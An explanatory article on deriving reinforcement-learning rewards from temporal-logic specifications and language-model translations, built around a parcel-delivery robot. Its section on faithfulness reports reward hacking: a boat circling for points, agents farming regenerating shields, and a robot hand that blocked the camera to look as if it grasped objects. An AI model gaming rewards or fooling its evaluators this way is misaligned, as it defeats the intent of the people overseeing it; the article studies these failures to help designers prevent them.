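# Turning formal requirements and plain-language instructions into rewards, task abstractions and policy priors for reinforcement learning

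## What has to be translated, and into what

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. People mostly state what they want in words, as a list of requirements, a safety rule or an instruction, so somebody has to turn the words into numbers before learning can start. Researchers in one tradition write the requirements in a formal logic and compile them mechanically, while those in another give plain-language instructions to a language or image model and rely on its interpretation.

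Suppose a delivery robot in an office building is told, "Collect the parcel, then bring it to the desk, and stay out of the lab until it is delivered." A reinforcement-learning system needs quite a lot of further explanation to follow this instruction, though a new colleague would need none.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step the agent observes the current state (for the robot, say, its position in the building), takes an action such as moving one square north, and receives a reward and the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

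The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a way of picking the starting state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in their tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm usually knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. It can only reset the environment to a starting state, take a step, and observe what happens. The field measures experience in these environment steps.

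What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot receives a single reward of 1 on delivery. The return is about 0.82 if delivery takes 20 steps and about 0.67 if it takes 40. Discounting therefore favors the faster route, even though speed was not part of the instruction. Because outcomes involve chance, an optimal policy is one with the highest average return.

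In the basic setting, the reward depends only on the current state and action, which makes the parcel instruction hard to express. A robot that reaches the desk should be rewarded only if it first picked up the parcel from the mail room, but its position at the desk is the same either way. Adding "is carrying the parcel" to the state solves that case but not the clause about the lab. A robot that took the corridor and one that cut through the lab arrive at the same desk with the same parcel, yet only the first followed the instruction. Entering the lab is also a fault before delivery but allowed afterwards.

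Jothimurugan and colleagues give an even smaller example, a trip to some place and back. No reward based on state and action alone can express it, because the right direction at any point depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on. Rewards that depend on history in this way are called "non-Markovian", and *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* treats them as the usual case for real-world instructions. Adding memory to the state solves the problem. For the parcel, the memory only has to distinguish four situations: not yet collected, collected but not delivered, delivered, and entered the lab too early. A reward machine, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, is a small automaton that keeps this kind of record and gives rewards based on it.

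### Rewards written by hand

The obvious reward for the robot is 1 for a correct delivery and 0 for everything else. This matches the instruction well but is hard to learn from. A robot that starts out moving at random will almost never fetch the parcel and then reach the desk without crossing the lab, and until it does so once, every attempt earns 0. Researchers call such a reward sparse. They usually make it dense by adding a little reward for approaching the mail room, some for picking up the parcel and a penalty for being in the lab.

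Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this step. Reward engineering mixes two jobs: stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns (reward shaping). The guiding rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a special form.

In practice, designers mostly adjust the reward function until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving. Researchers behind eight of them described how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. Only one of the ten publications fully reported its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

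The same researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience or training design a reward. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, plus a learning algorithm and its settings. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had the right optimal policy. With food and water in opposite corners, 47% did, so 53% of participants failed to encode the task.

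One participant assigned a reward of −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Drinking gives a steady 0.3 per step. Eating gives 1 per step, but thirst returns after about ten steps on average, and the walk back to the water, up to nine steps long, then gives about −1 per step. Like this participant, most (83%) ranked how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

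Most participants were students, and Booth and colleagues tested a single toy domain, so the percentages should not be applied to professional robotics. Still, setting four numbers in a grid is about as easy as reward design gets, and 97% of participants shaped the reward even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one.

### Three things to derive from a specification

If people are bad at writing reward values directly, they can write down the requirement as a specification and derive the values from that. A specification may be a logical formula, an instruction, or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). It can supply the learner with rewards, task abstractions and policy priors.

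A **reward model** is any function, written or learned, that assigns rewards to behaviour. With one, the designer does not have to invent and balance numbers. If it also rewards partial progress, the learner does much less blind searching before its first success.

A **task abstraction** is a simplified description of the task that keeps only the subgoals or state variables that matter. For the parcel, it might be "reach the mail room, then reach the desk, lab closed", leaving out details such as the colour of the carpet and other people's post. The learner then has two short problems to solve instead of one long one, and fewer states to tell apart. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to read the task description and the history of states and goals, then propose the next goal in words. The policy chooses its action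 from the current state and that goal.

A **policy prior** is a distribution over actions derived from the instruction. Learning starts from this distribution, or training keeps the policy close to it. For example, a language model trained on a lot of text about offices gives "walk towards the mail room" a higher probability than "turn in circles". This lets the agent skip the early part of training, when it would otherwise act almost at random.

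*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) finds roughly the same division in existing systems, which use language models to plan subgoals, to supply rewards (often as program code) or, at the extreme, to act as the policy itself. *MIRA* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that agents need fewer samples when language models extract task knowledge for them, and that policies built on language models generalise better, particularly on long tasks with sparse rewards.

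Mistakes in the reward, the task abstraction and the starting policy have different consequences. With a correct reward and enough training, an agent can usually recover from a bad starting policy, though less easily if training holds it close to that policy. A bad abstraction can make the task unsolvable, for instance by leaving out whether the parcel has been collected in a delivery task. A bad reward model is worse in one respect, because more training makes the agent better at the wrong task.

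### Writing effort and training experience

When a person spends less time writing a specification, training on it can take more environment steps. The sparse delivery reward takes a minute to write, but an agent may need an enormous number of steps to learn from it. Training can be quick with a carefully shaped reward, though adjusting that reward can take weeks.

Booth and colleagues trained agents in their grid world for 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or about a million steps, which took 3 to 11 minutes per agent for the neural-network methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems in which language models write and revise reward code, gives an example budget of five rounds with ten candidate rewards each and a million training steps per candidate, for a total of 50 million steps. A physical robot taking ten actions a second would need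 about 28 hours for one million steps and 58 days for 50 million, which is why most of this work happens in simulation. A language model that writes reward code in seconds saves the designer effort, but how much training experience it saves, if any, depends on how many candidates must be trained before one works.

### Where the intent gets lost

A requirement becomes a specification, then a reward, and finally trained behaviour. The designer's intent can be distorted at every step. In *HPRS*, a paper on deriving robot rewards from task requirements, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) state the aim as a reward signal that faithfully reflects the designer's intentions.

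The main loss between requirement and specification is whatever nobody thought to write down. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent. It omits constraints the user took for granted and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. The parcel instruction, for example, does not forbid throwing the parcel at the desk. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

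A correct specification can still yield a wrong reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who classify such errors as misweighting, ontological or scope errors. For the parcel robot, misweighting would be a lab penalty so small that the robot still gets more reward by taking the shortcut. An ontological error would be to measure the wrong thing, such as the robot's closeness to the desk instead of the parcel's arrival. A scope error would be to apply the penalty only at the lab's front door.

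The reward also depends on someone or something observing the behaviour correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, retells the case of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its attempts from single-camera video, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

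The last link, from reward to trained behaviour, can fail even when the reward looks accurate. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model learned from data can have a low error on that data and still produce a policy with large regret, a return far below the best achievable. As training changes the agent's behaviour, the agent reaches situations that were rare in the data, where the model's errors can be large.

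### Faithfulness and reward hacking

Faithfulness is how well behaviour that scores highly under the derived reward matches the requirement. The definition focuses on high-scoring behaviour because training pushes the agent towards it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a stricter test for a related idea, counting a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. A reward that ranks two failed deliveries in the wrong order is misspecified by that test, but it could still be faithful if everything near the top of its scale is a proper delivery.

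Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on a reward but fails the requirement the reward stands for. The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward. Dharna and colleagues recount that the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and ran into other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the race. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging the enemy learned to let enemy units regenerate their shields so they could damage them again. The CoastRunners reward might have worked if the targets had not reappeared. Whether a reward is faithful to its requirement therefore depends on the environment, and a designer cannot establish it by reading the reward function alone.

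Skalse and colleagues formalised this problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises their definition: a true reward and its stand-in, or proxy, are hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, across all possible policies, a proxy that orders them differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it ranks all policies equally. Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces is harmful or even bad, so a designer has to check the trained behaviour against the whole instruction. For example, a robot that always delivers the parcel to the desk, but goes through a lab it was told to avoid, would have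 a perfect delivery record despite disobeying on every run.

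## Writing the requirement as a logical formula

When a designer writes a reward by hand, readers have to infer the requirement from the numbers it assigns to behaviour. A temporal logic formula separates the agent's complete runs that meet the requirement from those that do not, so the designer can test it on examples before training starts. The usual logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

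### The operators

LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the current state. Three are enough for the parcel robot: lab ("the robot is in the lab"), parcel ("the robot holds the parcel") and desk ("the robot is at the desk"). At each step, a labelling function (a program or model) reads the agent's observation and lists the propositions that hold. The sequence of these lists is the trace. For example, in the trace {}, {parcel}, {parcel, desk}, the robot starts without the parcel, picks it up and carries it to the desk.

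Formulas combine propositions with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), plus four operators about time:

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) defines p U q ("p until q") as holding at step i exactly when q holds at some step k ≥ i and p holds at every step from i up to but not including k. "Eventually p", written F p, is shorthand for true U p, and "always p", written G p, is shorthand for ¬F¬p. Operators can be nested. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that p holds at every step from some point on.

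Conventions differ on whether p must still hold at step k itself. *RESTL*, by Fang, Jin and colleagues, requires it in its definition for numerical signals, so "the engine is off until it is on" can never be true. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which also deals with numerical signals, does not require it. A designer who moves a formula from one tool to another therefore has to check which convention each tool uses.

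### Finite runs and numerical signals

Standard LTL describes traces that never end, which suits a robot on permanent patrol. For runs that end, such as the parcel robot's training episodes, researchers use a finite-trace version called LTLf. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses it for a service robot that picks up and delivers objects. The symbols are the same in LTLf, but some of their meanings change. At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. G F p and F G p both mean only that p holds at the last step. If an instruction to keep returning to the mail room is written as G F p, the robot can satisfy it by ignoring the mail room until the episode is about to end.

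Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with comparisons on measured quantities, and its operators carry time limits. Fang and colleagues give a requirement for a vehicle's transmission: during the next 21 time units, whenever the velocity exceeds 40, the engine speed must drop below 2500 within four time units. As a formula:

G[0,21](velocity > 40 → F[1,4](RPM < 2500))

The sentence leaves open whether an engine speed counts if it is below 2500 only at the instant when the velocity passes 40. The formula rules this out because its inner interval starts at 1. STL also has a numerical measure called robustness, which *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes as the degree to which a signal satisfies or violates the formula.

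LTLf is the natural choice for a task that ends and is about events and their order. Ordinary LTL suits behaviour that must go on indefinitely. STL's extra parameters are justified when the requirement includes a quantity or a deadline, such as "deliver within two minutes" or "never come closer than half a metre to a person".

### The parcel instruction as a formula

"Collect the parcel, then bring it to the desk, and stay out of the lab until it is delivered" becomes

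¬lab U (parcel ∧ (¬lab U desk))

In words, the robot stays out of the lab until it holds the parcel, and from that moment it stays out until it is at the desk. The inner "until" starts where the outer one ends, which puts the two goals in order.

| Trace | Meets the formula? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {}, {parcel}, {parcel}, {parcel, desk}, {lab} | Yes | The robot collects the parcel and reaches the desk without entering the lab. It visits the lab only after delivery, when the formula restricts nothing. |
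| {}, {parcel}, {parcel, lab}, {parcel, desk} | No | The robot cuts through the lab on its way to the desk. |
| {}, {desk}, {parcel}, {parcel} | No | The robot visits the desk empty-handed, then collects the parcel and never returns. |

The formula also accepts the trace {}, {parcel}, {}, {desk}, in which the robot drops the parcel in the corridor, because it requires the parcel only at the moment of pick-up. Replacing desk with desk ∧ parcel fixes this. The whole formula then simplifies to ¬lab U (desk ∧ parcel), since a robot that holds the parcel at the desk must have picked it up at some point. If the robot cannot put the parcel down early, the original and simplified formulas agree, and the original has the advantage that it includes the pick-up as a step a designer can reward separately.

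### Where formulas go wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread LTL. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team ran four surveys between 2020 and 2022. The first, with 90 students in an applied logic course, collected candidate misconceptions. The later ones tested these on 57 students, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who thought aloud as they answered.

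Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong when translating English into LTL and 23% wrong when explaining a formula in English. The researchers got 28% and 15% wrong, and the 11 students got 47% and 24% wrong. Some of the writing errors came from reading the English differently rather than from confusion about logic. Eighteen of the students' formulas were correct for another reasonable reading of the sentence, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is off now.

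The most common writing error was a missing "always" (G). For the parcel robot, parcel → F desk seems to mean "once it has the parcel, the robot gets to the desk". Without a G in front, the requirement applies only if the robot has the parcel at the first step, so any run that starts without the parcel satisfies the formula.

When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students and most of the 11 mistook LTL's strong "until" operator for the weak one. The strong operator, p U q, requires q to happen eventually. The weak one, p W q, also allows p to hold forever without q, and everyday English often uses "until" in this sense. For example, "Stay out of the lab until the parcel is delivered" does not by itself imply that the parcel will be delivered. If a designer writes W for both operators in the parcel formula, a robot that sits on its charger all day satisfies it.

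A formula can also describe deliveries correctly without requiring the robot to make one. G(parcel → F desk) means that whenever the robot holds the parcel, it later reaches the desk. An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a robot that never touches the parcel satisfies the formula, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This matters more in reinforcement learning than in checking a finished design, because doing nothing is among the first things a learner tries, and here it would earn full reward. The designer can fix this by also requiring the robot to hold the parcel at some point: F parcel ∧ G(parcel → F desk). To test for vacuity, a designer can replace desk with "false" and see whether the run still passes. If it does, the desk requirement did not constrain that run. Engineers have worked on automating such tests for decades; *claimcheck* (2026), on the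 faithfulness of specifications, cites a 2001 article on detecting vacuity efficiently.

It is just as easy to reverse an if-then statement by mistake. Suppose the robot may enter the lab only after delivery. Let delivered be a proposition that stays true once the parcel has arrived. The correct formula is G(lab → delivered). The reversed version, G(delivered → lab), lets the robot enter the lab before delivery and requires it to be there at all times afterwards. Language models make the same mistake. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models a requirement that allowed manual override of a system except under two named conditions. GPT-5-mini wrote a formula that amounted to "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". That formula is true whenever one of the conditions holds, so it never rules out the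 forbidden override. Across the six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

### Asking people to approve a formula

A designer who does not write the formula may still have to approve it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used a game of capture the flag on a grid to test how well people do this. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases. In each case, they saw a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some permitted plan would lose.

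Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points; random guessing among three answers would give 33%. They tended to approve specifications, so they were mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

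The task was new to every participant and harder than comparing a formula with one's own intention, so the 45% figure doesn't estimate how often designers approve bad specifications. The direction of the errors is still a concern for anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that presented temporal-logic specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

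### Translation by language model

Language models can now write the formula, and some write a reward machine directly instead. Translation into LTL usually has several stages. The model first replaces the phrases that describe conditions with placeholders, so the parcel instruction becomes roughly "prop_1, then prop_2, and not prop_3 until prop_2". It then translates this version into a formula. Finally, it links each placeholder to a condition that the robot's software can detect, a step called grounding.

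To score the result, researchers check whether it is equivalent to a reference formula. They don't compare the text because differently written formulas can mean the same thing, as G p and ¬F¬p do. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ. A program such as Spot can check this by converting formulas into automata, machines with finitely many states that accept exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

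A user with a new instruction has no reference formula to compare against, which leaves only weaker automatic checks: whether the formula is grammatical, whether some trace could satisfy it, and whether some trace could violate it. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how many errors these checks catch. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and medical devices, and rewarded it for formulas that passed. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The checks caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas. In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that passed, 41 had the wrong scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r), and 28 confused similar operators, most often strong and weak "until". The vacuous formula G(parcel → F desk) would also pass all three checks.

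In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) studied how translation accuracy depends on the formula. They generated random formulas, discarded contradictions and trivial truths, and kept 897 distinct ones, then added 578 rewritten versions for a total of 1,475. A rule-based program turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models each paraphrased the result, giving four sentences per formula and 5,900 sentence-formula pairs.

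Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula for 67.7% of the sentences, GPT-5.5 for 62.8%, GPT-5.4 for 59.0%, Mistral Medium for 51.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 44.5%. Adding six worked examples raised these scores by 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in June 2026, so the pattern of failures is more useful than the ranking. Accuracy was lower for larger formulas and for those with more deeply nested temporal operators. It was most strongly linked to the size of the automaton, which is roughly the number of different situations the formula must distinguish. Sentence length hardly mattered once the researchers accounted for these factors.

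They also tested the whole chain on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of the instructions correctly. The software built a working controller for 97.3% of the correct formulas it could handle, and all of those controllers met their formulas. Almost all the failures therefore came from the translation.

### Why the scores disagree

Other studies report anything from 28% to 100%.

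| Study | Test material | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences from 1,475 generated formulas | Equivalent to the reference | 67.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Quansah and Bonnah | A tenth of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields | Equivalent to the reference | 27.8% (their own model) |
| English and colleagues (VLTL-Bench) | 43 sentence patterns filled in for three settings | Equivalent to the reference | 100% with placeholders supplied, 46–60% without |
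| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real documents | A person judges the meaning | 63–83% at the first attempt (six models) |

The difference between models explains only part of this. *NL2TL*, a translation system built on the small language model T5, reached over 95% on its own data in 2023, according to *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). English and colleagues measured 100% for it on VLTL-Bench when they supplied the placeholders. Quansah and Bonnah ran it with help from GPT-4 on their own requirements and measured 6.8%. Their test contains much more deeply nested formulas, and the system had to use definitions of the propositions that it was not designed for. In VLTL-Bench, thousands of sentences share 43 patterns, so a system that has learned the patterns has little left to work out.

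Supplying the placeholders makes the task much easier. When English and colleagues combined the best component for each stage and let the system find and ground the propositions itself, accuracy fell to 60% for traffic lights, 54% for search and rescue and 46% for a warehouse. They used small, old models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, so accuracy may fall less with newer ones.

Benchmarks also translate similar sentences differently. In one of Bayat and colleagues' worked examples, the expected translation of "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" is prop_1 → G prop_2. The formula has no G in front, so the rule applies only if prop_1 holds at the first step. VLTL-Bench has a similar if-then sentence, without the word "always", whose reference formula does start with G. A model that follows one convention fails under the other. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences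 that no model had translated correctly and rewrote some of them, which made up 29.3% of all their paraphrases. The average score rose by about 9 points with the same models.

In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous requirements. "Every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 36 hard sentences from an earlier benchmark. It scored 50.0% when only one expert's reading counted and 63.9% when any plausible reading did. Their system looks up similar solved examples before it translates. When the collection included examples with the same structure as 15 of the 36 test sentences, the stricter score rose to 75.0%. VLTL-Bench grew out of the same 36 sentences, so the gap between 50% and 100% seems to reflect how systems were prepared and scored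 more than their skill in logic.

Human markers can accept a wider range of correct formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own propositions and used the reference formulas only as guides. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% of first attempts correct, and GPT-5-mini did worst, with 63%. Five attempts per requirement gave 450 formulas to judge, but there were only 15 requirements, so a model that always fails one of them loses nearly 7 percentage points. The models did well when the sentence spelled out a trigger and a response. They did badly on "only the caller may talk, others may only listen", often formalising one half and leaving out the other. Some researchers use a language model to mark the formulas instead. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) does this for a related logic, because an equivalence check fails when two formulas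 use different names for the same condition.

No single percentage from these studies predicts how well a model will translate a new instruction. For an instruction as short as the one in the parcel task, the results on simple formulas are the relevant ones. The main risks are that the model misinterprets the instruction or links its words to the wrong propositions.

### Checking the meaning with the user

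When there is no reference formula to compare against, someone who knows the intended meaning has to judge the translation. Bayat and colleagues' software uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English, a step called back-translation, and builds nothing until the user confirms the sentence. Using rules instead of a language model for this step keeps a second model from writing a sentence that hides the first one's mistake.

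However, plain English can hide the errors that matter. Under such rules, the parcel formula becomes roughly "the robot is not in the lab until it holds the parcel and the robot is not in the lab until it is at the desk". Without brackets, the same sentence also describes (¬lab U parcel) ∧ (¬lab U desk), which sets no order and accepts a robot that visits the desk before collecting the parcel. The word "until" also doesn't show whether the operator is strong or weak. Indentation would restore the structure, but Siu and colleagues' participants were no more accurate with indented English that put each proposition on its own line than with raw formulas. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how often users confirm a wrong formula.

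A system can also keep several readings open. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) output a list of candidate formulas with plausibility scores. The user must still choose between them, and Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the specifications. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the user labels such runs, or traces, as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it, which makes it practical to start from millions of formulas. One trace is enough to distinguish the two readings of the parcel sentence. In this trace, the robot goes to the desk empty-handed, then fetches the parcel and stops. A user who has never seen a formula can say that this is not a delivery, which eliminates the unordered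 reading.

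## Turning the formula into an automaton and a reward

Once a designer has chosen a formula, software can derive a reward from it by fixed rules. The software converts the formula into an automaton, attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions, and combines the automaton with the environment to form a larger MDP. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on that MDP.

### From formula to automaton

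Any LTLf formula can be translated into a deterministic automaton, in which each state and label lead to exactly one next state. A label is the set of propositions that hold at one step. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the last label.

Each state of the automaton represents the part of the requirement that still has to be met. In the parcel formula, ¬lab U (parcel ∧ (¬lab U desk)), that is the whole formula at the start and only ¬lab U desk once the robot holds the parcel. When the robot then reaches the desk, nothing remains to be met. If it enters the lab before that, the requirement can no longer be met. The automaton therefore has four states: start, carrying, delivered and failed.

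Alechina and Logan's teaching slides on reward machines, *Lecture 2*, describe the usual procedure. A tool such as Spot or LTLf2DFA first builds a nondeterministic automaton, in which one label may allow several next states, and then converts it into a deterministic one. In the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, roughly 2^(2ⁿ), but the parcel formula needs far fewer.

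The wording of the formula affects the automaton. For the shorter version, ¬lab U (desk ∧ parcel), the smallest automaton has only three states, because picking up the parcel no longer changes what remains to be satisfied.

### The reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the simple version as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. For a machine state u and a label σ, δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state and δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward as a number. In the general version, δᵣ returns a function that computes the reward from the environment's state and the action, so the reward can include, for example, a penalty for using too much motor force.

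The parcel machine starts in "start", and its terminal states are "delivered" and "failed".

| Machine state | What the label contains | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | neither lab nor parcel | start | 0 |
| start | parcel, not lab | carrying | 0 |
| start | lab | failed | 0 |
| carrying | neither lab nor desk | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | desk | delivered | 1 |
| carrying | lab | failed | 0 |

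(The table leaves out combinations that can't occur in this building, such as being in the lab and at the desk at once.)

In the trace {}, {parcel}, {parcel}, {parcel, desk}, the first label leaves the machine in start, the second moves it to carrying, the third leaves it there, and the fourth moves it to delivered. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the third label were {parcel, lab}, the machine would move to failed and the episode would end with a return of 0.

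The episode has to end on delivery, or the designer has to prevent repeated rewards in some other way. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give a reward at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula, so a robot that had delivered the parcel would receive 1 again at each later step. For a similar task, bringing coffee to an office, they added a clause to the formula so that the agent could collect the reward only once.

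Their construction also handles several requirements at once. The designer lists pairs of a reward and a formula, and the software builds an automaton for each formula. The reward machine runs all the automata in parallel and adds up the rewards. The number of states in the reward machine is at most the product of the numbers of states in the automata, so three automata with four states each can need 64 states.

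A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't count without limit. For example, it can't base a robot's reward on how many parcels the robot has ever delivered. Alechina and Logan list extensions that add counters or a stack of stored symbols for such tasks.

### The product MDP

The product MDP gives the agent the memory it needs by adding the machine state to the environment's state. If the environment is in state s and the machine is in state u, the product state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩. When action a takes the environment from s to s′, the labelling function reads that step and the machine moves accordingly:

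P(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The robot's state in the corridor is now different before and after the pick-up, so it can act differently each time. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for ordinary MDPs therefore finds one here, provided the labelling function is correct.

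The drawback is a larger state space. An office with 100 squares and a four-state machine gives up to 400 product states. A learner that treats these states as unrelated has to learn the way to the desk separately for each machine state in which it needs to go there.

### Reusing each step for every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this waste with a change to Q-learning, a standard algorithm. Q-learning estimates a value q(s, u, a) for each product state and action: the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards

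r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent then prefers actions with high values.

Because the designer has written down the machine, the software can also work out what reward the same physical step would have earned from any other machine state. Suppose the robot observes only its position and picks up the parcel automatically on entering the mail room. Early in training, it wanders to the desk without the parcel. That step earns a reward of 0 and leaves the machine in the start state. If the machine had been in the carrying state, the same step would have delivered the parcel and earned 1. The software makes a learning update for each case, so the robot begins to learn the way to the desk before it has found the mail room.

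Toro Icarte and colleagues' earlier method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps one value function per machine state and updates all of them after each step. The later version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses a single value function that takes the machine state as an input, and it adds the imagined experiences to the real ones. The two methods are identical when the values are stored in a table, but CRM is easier to build with neural networks because the extra experiences go into the store of past steps from which the network learns. The table version still converges to an optimal policy because each imagined step has the same transition probabilities as a real one.

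The savings can be large, though both papers report them as learning curves rather than as a ratio of steps saved. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, CRM beat ordinary learning on the product MDP in every domain. The gap was modest for a single task in a small office grid and much larger in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent had to gather materials and use tools in the right order. The gap also grew when one agent learned several tasks, because each step could then update the machine states of every task.

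In one experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM, it completed an average of 9 laps by the end of training. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, was no better than random on the product MDP after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

The researchers also designed a task on which CRM should struggle. The robot had to pass a row of markers and earned its reward only at the last one. Imagining a different machine state for a step rarely produces a reward on this task, and CRM worked only in some runs. Hierarchical learning, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, did best and reached the last marker in under 90 steps. On the lap task, it managed only about 6 laps. Each of its policies tried to reach the next point as fast as possible,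 so the robot overshot before turning. The CRM agent learned to brake in time.

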